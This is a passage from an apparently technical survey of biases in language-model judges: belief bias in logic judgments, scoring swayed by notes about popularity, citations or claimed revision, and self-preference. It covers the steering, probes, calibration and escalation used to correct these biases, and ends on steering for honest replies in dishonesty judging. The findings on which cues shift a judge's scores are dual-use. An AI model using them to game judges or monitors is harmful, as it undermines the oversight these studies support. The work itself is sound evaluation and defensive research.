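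Using predicted labels also complicates the paper's main explanation. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar validity and plausibility directions had larger content effects, by about 0.056 for each 0.1 of similarity. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the overlap between the two concepts helps explain the bias. But a biased judge calls more arguments "valid" when their conclusions are plausible, which by itself makes the validity direction point towards plausibility. Based on the accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B, 67% of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Some of the correlation could arise this way even if the model represented actual validity and plausibility separately.

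The similarity might also reflect a shared tendency to approve, since "valid" and "true" are both favourable answers. The two control tasks don't fully rule this out, because "broader term" and "harmless" are not approvals in the same sense. A better control would be an unrelated question with a favourable answer, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

Written reasoning sharply reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity between the directions. This suggests that overlap alone is not enough to produce a large bias, and that the bias can be removed without separating the directions.

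### A debiasing vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with a vector that requires no validity labels:

d = (average h on all validity questions) − (average h on all plausibility questions)

h′ = h + 1.5·d

They added it at one layer during validity judgments, to push the activations towards the logic task and away from the factual one.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
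|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 96.7% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the edit removed most of the bias but barely reduced the number of errors. The published figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% where logic and belief conflict, and fell from 99% to 86% where they agree. Logic and belief usually agree in ordinary arguments, so an overseer who expects mostly those would get less accurate verdicts with this edit.

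The gain for Qwen3-14B is much more useful if it is right. Its accuracy of 96.70% is identical to the main results' figure for the same model with written reasoning. The appendix gives 98.47% for the model with written reasoning, so one of these numbers may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer by comparing accuracy and content effect across layers and mention no separate validation set, so both results may be somewhat optimistic.

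### Fixed steering

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, generated about 16,000 syllogisms and steered eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their vector, Δ, is the average activation for right verdicts minus the average for wrong ones. They computed Δ on 2,400 training arguments, then added α·Δ to the activations on 2,400 test arguments, with values of α from −3 to 3. With fixed steering, which uses the same α for every argument, the best value was negative for two of the six models that improved. Negative values push activations away from those of right verdicts, so they would not be expected to help if Δ represented correct reasoning. Negative values generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones, so Δ acts largely as a control for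 how readily the model answers "valid". Moving the threshold on the logit margin might achieve part of the same gain, but the paper does not test this.

Their content effect also differs from the one above. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones, so a judge that always says "valid" scores 50 points instead of 0. SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, used the same approach for a 2026 task.

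This version never goes below zero, so chance differences between groups always count as bias. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, derived the score to expect from a completely unbiased judge with accuracy a and N arguments in each of the four groups:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With an accuracy of 90% and 600 arguments per group, this gives about 1.4 points. Steering reduced Qwen2.5 7B's content effect to 1.0, no more than chance would produce. Valentino and colleagues use the ratio of accuracy to content effect as their main score, but this ratio becomes unstable when the content effect is so small. For this model it rose from 16 to 94, although accuracy improved by only about one point.

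### Choosing the direction for each argument

Fixed steering did nothing for Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. If an edit that helps with valid arguments hurts with invalid ones, the obvious remedy is to choose its sign separately for each argument. Valentino and colleagues first adapted an existing method, CAST, which compares an argument's activations with one summary vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. Their own version, K-CAST, uses individual examples instead:

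1. Run the model on labelled training arguments. Store each argument's activations with its true label, +1 for valid and −1 for invalid.
2. Compute the activations h for a new argument.
3. Find the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to h.
4. Add up their labels. Let y be +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.
5. Steer with h′ = h − y·α·Δ.

Suppose k is 5 and the neighbours' labels are +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. The labels sum to +1, so the method treats the argument as valid and subtracts α·Δ, which makes a "valid" verdict more likely. The next table gives accuracy in percent and content effect in points.

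| Judge | Steering | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | 78.3 | 85.1 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 77.8 | 81.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
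| Qwen2.5 3B | CAST | 85.3 | 85.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.3 | 85.3 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

The gain of almost 15 points for Llama 3.2 3B is the best evidence in either study that a judge's activations can indicate validity better than its verdict does. K-CAST uses true labels, unlike the directions of Bertolazzi and colleagues. The neighbours' vote is in effect a probe, and steering moves the verdict towards it, so a strong enough edit would make the two match every time. An overseer could then use the vote directly instead of steering, but Valentino and colleagues don't report how accurate the vote is.

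The training and test arguments also came from the same set of logical forms, and the researchers don't describe holding any forms out. A new argument's nearest neighbours could then be arguments of the same form with different nouns, so the vote might amount to looking up the answer for that form. K-CAST needs a test on held-out forms, like the one Villuri and colleagues used for their probe, before anyone relies on it for unfamiliar arguments.

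### Side effects and other tasks

Valentino and colleagues checked whether fixed steering harmed three models in other ways. They measured perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary English text and accuracy on two other reasoning tasks, ProntoQA and Rulebreakers. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers contains cases where strict logic and factual knowledge support different conclusions.

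| Judge | English perplexity | ProntoQA accuracy | Rulebreakers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.3 → 24.8 | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0 → 20.6 | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6 → 15.2 | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

The effect on language was small for Llama and Qwen and larger for Gemma. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy rose in two cases, fell in three and stayed the same in one, so steering fitted to syllogisms gave no reliable benefit elsewhere. The steering still worked when the researchers reworded the instructions. All these tests used fixed steering, so they don't show how K-CAST behaves on other tasks.

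### Steering compared with written reasoning

In the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, reasoning worked clearly better than the debiasing vector for Qwen2.5-32B. It raised accuracy to 94.6%, compared with 82.2% for the vector, and the content effect was similar. For Qwen3-14B, the two methods were close, even if the questionable accuracy figure for the vector is correct.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result with a newer steering method in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained small networks to predict the activations a model would have if letters replaced the nouns, as in "All A are B". The method blends these predictions into the model's activations on the original argument. The next table compares this method with step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning, scoring each by accuracy × (1 − belief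 bias).

| Judge | Unaided | Steering | Step-by-step reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 95.4 | 81.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.3 | 97.8 | 83.1 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 96.1 | 34.3 | 88.1 |
| Mean of six models | 58.1 | 97.0 | 72.0 | 95.9 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because Maraia and colleagues averaged steering over three splits of the data but ran the alternatives on only one. More importantly, Qwen3-14B would score about 97 with reasoning based on the appendix figures of Bertolazzi and colleagues, well above the 83.1 here. The two studies used related syllogisms but different prompts, and perhaps different amounts of reasoning. The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on how the model reasons, and "step-by-step reasoning" may be a much weaker method in one paper than in another.

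The wording of the arguments matters too. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B with reasoning scored 97.9% on sentences built from simple templates. Kartáč and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 on the SemEval arguments, which have more varied phrasing, such as "Every single bird is an animal". It scored only 84.2%, with a content effect of 14.7 points. Some of the labels were wrong, but probably too few to explain the difference.

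Reasoning doesn't always remove belief bias. *DERELAB* (2026) studied how models revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicts them, and found a significant bias towards prior beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended reasoning did suppress the bias in Qwen3-32B. But reasoning models also accept flawed mathematics when the answer is right (see "Graders that accept flawed mathematics when the answer is right").

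Written reasoning can add hundreds or thousands of tokens to every verdict, but it needs no labels and works on models whose activations are inaccessible. It is the sensible first choice for a moderate number of important judgments, especially with a capable model. Fixed steering adds almost no computation per verdict, and K-CAST adds a quick search through stored examples. Both require access to the activations and a labelled set of arguments similar to those the model will judge. They make most sense for a small open model that gives a very large number of short verdicts in one format. The newer method of Maraia and colleagues runs the model twice per argument, which still takes much less computation than long reasoning.

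An overseer also needs to be able to turn steering off, because a judge should ignore whether a conclusion is true when assessing logic but not when assessing factual accuracy. Maraia and colleagues found that their edit reduced accuracy more on factual exam questions than on reasoning questions.

When an argument is simple enough to translate into formal logic, a program can check it more reliably than either method. Kartáč and colleagues used their small model only to translate the arguments and used a theorem prover to judge them, which raised accuracy to 95.8% and cut the content effect to 2.3 points. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, then looked up whether that form is valid. This method judged every English argument correctly, compared with 98.4% when Gemini judged them directly.

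## Scoring judges swayed by reputation, popularity and claimed revision

A judge that scores one answer at a time can also react to a note attached to the answer, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked it, which, unlike the believability of a conclusion, is not a fact about the argument. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the effects of these notes in judges' activations. They tested seven judges with seven kinds of surface cue on questions from nine benchmarks. They always compared a judge's score with the score the same judge gave without the cue, never with a human grade, so their results can show that a score is biased but not what the right score would be.

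### Matched answers

The researchers took 500 questions from each benchmark and had a pool of six models answer them. For every cue, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer, producing 63,000 altered answers in all. For four of the cues, a fixed template added a label or note without changing the answer. For the others, a language model inserted citations or lightly reworded the text. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10.

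The table shows the cues and the average change in Llama 3.1 8B's score, from a starting average of 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Change, favourable | Change, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Most reviewers liked it | Few reviewers liked it | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | A known extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | An academic-style reference | "Citation needed" marks | +0.02 | −0.79 |
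| Length | A few extra phrases | Shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claimed revision | Carefully revised | Raw, unreviewed AI output | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Claimed source | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | Emotional | +0.17 | −0.07 |

To check that the cues left quality unchanged, graduate students compared altered answers with the originals for every cue except the claimed source. Their average ratings of overall quality were between 2.94 and 2.99, where 3 means "equal". But the students could compare the two versions and see that the text was the same, while the judge had only one version. If a reader can't check an answer, a note that few reviewers liked it is real evidence of its quality.

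The published prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If they are complete, the judge had to score answers such as "(B), a forest" without knowing the question, so some reliance on the notes would be reasonable. Repeating the test with the question in the prompt would show how much of the effect is bias.

### Larger penalties than rewards

On the test questions, unfavourable cues lowered the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave by 0.85 points on average, while favourable ones raised them by 0.24. The 0.24 excludes popularity and identity, whose favourable versions lowered the score. On the full set of questions, the average gain across all seven cues was only 0.07 points, and the average loss was 0.70, ten times as large. All seven judges showed the same pattern, with losses from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

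Some of the asymmetry may come from the choice of cues, because "known extremist" is a much stronger label than "LGBTQ+ advocate". But that can't explain why a high approval rating lowered the score, which looks more like the general penalty for added cues that Lukassen and colleagues found in judges from 2026. Those newer judges hardly reacted to claims about what most people prefer, at least when comparing two answers, so the large popularity effect may be partly specific to older models.

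High starting scores don't explain the asymmetry. Xu and colleagues told the judges to be strict, which lowered GPT-4.1's average from about 8.5 to 5.3 and left room for increases. The strict prompt also roughly halved GPT-4.1's penalty for unfavourable cues. Written reasoning had helped with belief bias but made little difference here. Under the strict prompt, the penalty was 0.35 points with reasoning and 0.36 without it.

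The penalties also depend on the subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty for low popularity was 2.46 points on common-sense questions but 1.03 on biomedical ones, and the penalty for the extremist label was 2.03 points on questions about social stereotypes but 0.55 on school mathematics. An audit that uses one kind of question could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the bias on another.

### Estimating a bias direction

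For three open models, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the score. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and computed

Δh = h(with cue) − h(without cue)

Averaging these differences gives a bias direction for each cue. The researchers also tried five other estimates. Two, the geometric median and the main axis of variation, summarize the same differences. The other three come from classifiers trained to separate unaltered answers from the altered ones whose activations had moved furthest. Estimates of the same type nearly coincided (cosine similarities of at least 0.91), and those of different types agreed moderately (0.55–0.65). A single direction captures only 39–47% of the variation in Δh, while five directions capture 83–89%.

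This procedure needs no human labels, because anyone can add a note to an answer and see whether the score changes. But the score fell sharply in every pair selected for an unfavourable cue, so the direction may partly represent "this answer deserves a low score", whatever the reason. A useful control would be a direction computed from answers that lost points because they were actually worse.

### Steering scores down and back up

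To test whether the direction affects scores, the researchers added it to the activations of unaltered answers and subtracted it from those of answers with an unfavourable cue. They chose the layer at which altered and unaltered answers were easiest to tell apart. For the steering strength α, they took the value that moved the scores most while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid and preserving the answers' ranking at least as well as editing the text did. The search doubled α until one of these conditions failed, then narrowed down the limit. The resulting strengths ranged from about 2 to 76, so no single setting works for every cue and layer.

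The Wasserstein distance measures the shift as the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every score drops by two points, the distance is 2. The table gives the shifts for Llama 3.1 8B. Its last two columns show how much of a cue's effect disappeared after reverse steering or after a language model rewrote the answer to neutralize the cue.

| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random direction | Removed by steering | Removed by rewriting |
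|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 61% | 9% |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 | not reported | not reported |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 62% | 11% |
| Claimed revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 52% | 15% |

Random directions of the same strength had little effect, so the shifts don't come from disturbing the model in general. That is a fairly weak test, because a random direction almost certainly misses whatever determines the score. Swapping in a different cue's direction is a more informative test, and it had about 40–45% of the effect of the cue's own direction and roughly three to four times the effect of a random one. The cues thus seem to share a component, and each also seems to have a component of its own. The shared component could be a common response to unfavourable notes, or simply the representation of a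 low score. In three of the four rows, the strongest edit was at the model's last layer, where the activations are one step from the output.

The percentages make the repair look stronger than it is, because the Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions and ignores which answer received which score. If three answers deserve 4, 6 and 8 and the steered judge gives them 8, 4 and 6, the distance is zero. For popularity, the rank correlation between the repaired and the original scores was only 0.67. When the researchers required a correlation of at least 0.85, steering removed 38–45% of the shift. It removed 45–54% on pairs that they had not used to estimate the direction.

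The comparison with rewriting is also uneven. Reverse steering was applied only to answers whose score had already dropped by at least two points because of a known cue, and an overseer would not normally have that information. When the cue is a bracketed note, deleting the note restores the original answer exactly. A rule that strips reviewer ratings from every answer before judging is easy to write, although Xu and colleagues point out that cues in real answers aren't marked.

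The researchers present steering as a test of cause, not a finished remedy. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to change scores, but leave open whether judges normally rely on it. They also don't report how reverse steering affects ordinary answers, where it might raise scores that deserve to be low ("Judges that favour their own answers, and judges helped by steered comparisons" describes this kind of harm).

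### Predicting a lowered score

Xu and colleagues also used these directions to train a predictor to tell whether an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Like an ordinary probe, it linearly combines the products h·v for two estimates of the bias direction at each layer. They compared it with a more flexible model built from decision trees, which also received measures of how unusual the activations were and how they varied with content, and with GPT-4o-mini, which read only the answer's text. The table gives the AUCs.

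| Predictor | New questions, familiar benchmarks | Three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, bias directions only | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Decision trees, all features | 0.902 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o-mini, text only | 0.638 | 0.624 |

The decision trees had reached 0.93 during development, so their score fell much more on unseen benchmarks than the linear predictor's did. The pattern held with five other choices of held-out benchmarks, where the linear predictor scored between 0.798 and 0.832 and the trees between 0.732 and 0.764.

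Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra features, which let the trees learn patterns specific to the training benchmarks. For example, a tree could learn that a certain cue is harmful when the activations indicate a common-sense question, but this pattern is useless for a benchmark on another subject. The linear predictor has no separate measure of content and has to give each bias direction the same weight everywhere.

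The trees' flexibility also seems to hurt, since they can fit thresholds and combinations that hold only in the training data. On a test set that mixed familiar and unseen benchmarks, the linear predictor scored 0.854, while trees restricted to the bias directions scored 0.831, slightly below the 0.839 of trees with all the features. The extra features therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The lead over the text detector is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o-mini had no training examples while the other two predictors learned from thousands. The cues follow fixed formats and differ greatly in their effects, from 0.07 points for an emotional tone to 1.56 for low popularity. A simple text classifier that recognized the type of cue might therefore predict many of the losses. Without a comparison to such a classifier, it is unclear how much the activations add.

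The unseen benchmarks also contained the same seven cues as the training data, but an overseer would most want a warning about cues that nobody has catalogued. The swap experiment suggests that directions for known cues would only partly detect a new one. A test that holds out an entire type of cue would show whether this is true.

### Predicting a change of order

Shaik and colleagues predict a different kind of unreliability, whether a pairwise verdict will change when the answers swap places. Their probes beat a classifier that used only the judge's outputs and the answer lengths (see "Judges that prefer the longer or the first answer"). Because some choices may be more likely to flip, the probe might merely detect which answer the judge is about to choose. The researchers therefore compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same choice, and the probe's lead grew from 0.062–0.113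 to 0.108–0.126.

These probes could avoid many second judgments. On MT-Bench, 17.3% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts flipped, and the probe predicted these flips with an AUC of 0.853. If its scores for flipping and stable pairs form two bell curves of equal width, judging the riskiest 30% of pairs a second time would catch about three quarters of the flips, using 1.3 judgments per pair instead of 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same approach would catch a little over half. These are rough estimates, because Shaik and colleagues did not test a cut-off or measure how many judgments the probes would save.

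Even a correct warning doesn't show which answer is better. When a verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The first was right on about half of such pairs, so the second was right on about half too, and replacing one with the other would be no more accurate than chance.

### Corrections without activations

Some methods correct biased judgments using only texts and outputs. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats a bias as a systematic error in the judge's confidence within some group of pairs. Let f be the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and let y be 1 if people preferred it and 0 if they didn't. For each group and each band of confidence, the error is

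error = |average of (y − f)|

and the largest error over the bands is the bias for that group. Suppose a judge is about 80% confident in the first answer whenever that answer is longer, but people prefer it only 65% of the time. The error is 0.15, and the correction lowers the confidence to about 0.65. If the true rate were 40%, the correction would also reverse the verdict.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* finds such groups automatically from the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. On five benchmarks, the correction reduced errors related to position, length and model family by a median of 64%, 60% and 46%, respectively. The best results of the rival methods, which did not learn from human preferences, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Explicitly listing the suspected biases cut the remaining length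 error by about a third.

The main experiments used the same model as judge and as text encoder, but the method also accepts summaries from a separate model, so it can work with a judge available only through an online service. Its main drawback is that it needs human labels. The benchmarks had between 709 and 73,900 labelled pairs, and the gains were greatest on the largest benchmarks. Because the correction learns from those labels and from the texts, it is partly a second judge trained on human preferences. If people favour longer answers, the correction will learn to favour them too.

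Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, avoid human labels by limiting how much a bias can matter. They change the formatting of answers, for instance, and measure how far the scores typically move. They then pull all the scores towards a central value μ and add a little random noise:

new score = μ + s·(old score − μ) + noise

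With μ = 5 and s = 0.1, scores of 2, 5 and 8 become 4.7, 5 and 5.3 before noise is added, and a cue that used to lower a score by two points now lowers it by 0.2. The method guarantees that a cue of the measured kind will change the results by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the typical change after shrinking must be below about 0.035.

The shrinking alone produces this result. Independent noise pushes two sets of scores further apart on average, and the paper's formula allows the noise to be arbitrarily close to zero. But shrinking doesn't change the order of the answers. Suppose answer A deserves a 6 and B a 5, and a cue lowers A to 4. After shrinking, the cue lowers A from 5.1 to 4.9 while B stays at 5.0, so the worse answer still wins. The new scores had correlations of 61–99% with the judge's original rankings, but those rankings were biased,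 so a high correlation isn't evidence of accuracy. Feuer and colleagues don't claim that the scores are right. Their method is most useful when someone would otherwise read too much into large score differences.

### Referring doubtful verdicts

A detected bias shows which way a score may have moved, but the right score can still be unknown. Suppose a judge gives an answer 5 points, and the predictor indicates that a note about the answer's reviewers lowered the score by at least one point. The judge would probably have given 6 or more without the note, but that score could also be wrong, for example if the judge overlooked an error in the answer. Removing a bias also does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate ("Judges that prefer the longer or the first answer" describes edits to a length direction and to the attention heads behind position bias).

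An overseer can still act on a warning by passing the case to someone else, which requires knowing only that the verdict is unreliable. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set out a way to do this with a guarantee. A cheap judge keeps the verdicts in which its confidence is at least λ and passes the others to a stronger judge, which does the same. Cases that no judge is confident about receive no verdict and can go to a person. The aim is

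P(verdict agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is now the error rate the user will accept. To find λ, the researchers start with a very high cut-off and lower it step by step on a few hundred cases with human labels. At each step they compute a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, and they stop before it exceeds α. For example, if people disagree with 12 of 200 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 6% and the upper estimate, at 90% confidence, is about 9%, which satisfies a 10% limit. With 16 disagreements, the estimate is about 11% and the cut-off is too low.

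On summaries, the method met its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases. On chatbot answers, it gave verdicts on 79.1% of cases, with over 80% agreement, and the two cheaper judges decided 88.1% of those cases. Newer systems are similar. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an inexpensive judge that passes its uncertain cases to a stronger model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and, if still uncertain, leaves the case to a person.

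Confidence alone can miss biased verdicts, because a judge may be highly confident in a score that a cue has distorted. Jung and colleagues' guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. If people start adding fake reviewer ratings to their answers, the error rate can exceed the limit while confidence stays high. Radharapu and colleagues' probes directly estimate whether a verdict is right, but they too depend on their training data. The overseer could catch some of these cases by adding a bias predictor and referring any verdict with low confidence or high predicted bias. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Shaik and colleagues tested such a rule.

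All seven judges in the scoring study penalized unfavourable cues, so a second AI judge given the same text may well make the same mistake. Removing the suspicious note first avoids this when the note is easy to find. If a verdict depends on the order in which the two answers appear, the second judge should assess the pair in both orders. If its verdict also flips, the pair should go to a person.

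## Judges that favour their own answers, and judges helped by steered comparisons

An overseer who corrects biased verdicts automatically, instead of passing them to a person, will also change some verdicts that were right. Xu and colleagues steered scores in both directions (see "Scoring judges swayed by reputation, popularity and claimed revision") but did not measure this effect. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Breaking the Mirror* for a judge that favours its own answers.

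### When the judge's own answer really is better

A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so the choice alone doesn't show bias. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each summarize 1,000 news articles in one sentence, then asked Llama which summary it preferred. Three unrelated models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) voted on the same pairs, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the right answer. All the judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair where the order changed a judge's verdict. They sorted the rest into three groups.

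| Group | Llama's choice | Majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified self-preference | Its own summary | GPT-3.5's summary |
| Justified self-preference | Its own summary | Llama's summary |
| Agreement on the other summary | GPT-3.5's summary | GPT-3.5's summary |

The study has no group for the remaining case, where Llama rejects its own summary but the majority prefers it, so it can't show whether Llama also undervalues some of its summaries.

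The labels are least reliable in the first group, the cases labelled as biased, which matter most. People checked 283 of the majority's decisions and agreed with 84.7% of them in the second group and 90.5% in the third, but only 43.8% in the first. So in the first group, they sided with Llama slightly more often than with the three models. People checked only a few dozen of these cases, so the true rate of agreement with the majority could be somewhat above half.

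### Steering towards the other summary

Barzdukas and colleagues built steering vectors in two ways. The first is the usual difference in averages, here the average activations for unbiased votes minus those for biased votes. The second adjusts a vector step by step until adding it changes the vote. The training minimizes

loss = −log P(vote for the other summary) − log(1 − P(vote for its own))

The loss is about 4.6 if the judge gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and about 0.2 if the probabilities are reversed. In every training example, the other summary was supposed to win, so the loss does not penalise the vector for overturning justified votes.

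The researchers built each vector once with authorship hidden and once with the summaries labelled as the judge's own or another model's. In the labelled version, they also told Llama to consider its own writing preferences, which comes close to asking for self-preference. They compared the vectors with a written warning about the bias and with direct preference optimization, which trained the judge to vote with the majority. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. High figures are good in the first column and bad in the other two.

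| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Agreement on the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| Preference training | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Averaged vector, authorship labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimized vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Optimized vector, authorship labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 |

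The first row is hard to believe, because it would mean that the warning reversed every justified vote for Llama's own summaries and no unjustified one. The last two figures in that row may instead be the share of verdicts that stayed the same, and the bottom row may have the same problem.

The averaged vectors changed justified and unjustified self-votes almost equally often, so they mostly push the judge towards the other summary. The rule "always choose the other summary" would correct every unjustified self-vote and, unlike the vectors, leave all the votes in the third group unchanged.

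Barzdukas and colleagues also report that steering brought Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary close to the rate at which the three models preferred it. The average can be close to that rate even if Llama chooses its own summary for the wrong articles.

### The break-even share of biased verdicts

A correction that repairs most biased verdicts can still lower accuracy if biased verdicts are rare. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right and 10 are biased and wrong. If a correction reverses 9 of the wrong verdicts but also 18 of the right ones, the number of right verdicts falls from 90 to 81 (72 + 9).

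Let b be the share of verdicts that are biased and wrong, r the repair rate (the share of those that the correction reverses) and d the damage rate (the share of right verdicts that it reverses). If there are two possible verdicts and no other errors, then

change in accuracy = b·r − (1 − b)·d

The correction helps when b·r is greater than (1 − b)·d, which rearranges to

b > d / (r + d)

In the invented example, r is 0.9 and d is 0.2, so the correction helps only if more than 18% of the verdicts are biased.

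By the same formula, if half of Llama's right votes were for its own summaries, the averaged vector with authorship hidden has a damage rate of 55% and raises accuracy only when more than 36% of verdicts are biased. The threshold is about 33% for the optimized vector with authorship hidden and about 16% for preference training. Judging by the rates of human agreement, between 11% and 22% of the checked decisions were unjustified self-votes. If other verdicts were similar, the optimized vector would have lowered accuracy, and so would the averaged one unless almost none of Llama's right votes were for its own summaries. Preference training would have roughly broken even, but its damage rates may be understated because the researchers describe training it on all the examples in the three groups.

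These calculations rely on the majority's labels. Going by the human judgments instead, reversing 100 self-votes labelled unjustified would correct about 44 verdicts and make 56 wrong, so even a steering method that did no harm to other verdicts would make the judge slightly worse.

### Self-preference or an unsure judge

The examples used to build the vectors may not show self-preference at all. A judge may vote for its own bad answer because it judges that question badly, and it might vote for anyone's bad answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a follow-up by largely the same team, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

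excess = P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions | 62.0 | 19.3 |
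| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, though substantial self-preference remained in some larger models. The results were similar when the researchers used only replacements with the same wrong answer, to account for judges favouring an answer because they believe it, whoever wrote it. The researchers warn that interventions built on uncontrolled examples may target the wrong thing, and mention steering vectors as a case where better measurement would help.

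Some judges are biased against their own answers and need the opposite correction, because pushing them further towards the other answer would increase their bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers to which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given nearly equal scores. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer from another model in both orders. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, led by LongCat-Flash-Chat (+0.307), and nine favoured other models' answers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.229).

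Their baseline adjusts for position bias, but not for a judge's preference for a style that it also happens to write in. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline averages half the rate of consistent verdicts.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by prompting the judge to pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. Prompts can also reduce other biases, at least in strong judges. In Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, a warning about appeals to authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. But the fake citations in that test always supported the wrong answer, so the test can't show whether the warning also makes the judge reject correct answers that come with citations.

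### An honest alternative for comparison

Steering can also help a judge without touching it. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, steer the model being judged, so that it writes a more honest reply for the judge to compare with the original. They call the method JUSSA, for Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives:

1. Take one question and two replies from the model, one to a plain prompt and one to a prompt that encourages dishonesty.
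2. Train a vector that makes the honest reply likely even under the dishonest prompt.
3. For each reply to be judged, have the model answer the same prompt again with the vector added at one layer.
4. Show the judge the original and steered replies, and have it score both for dishonesty from 0 to 10.
5. Keep only the score of the original.

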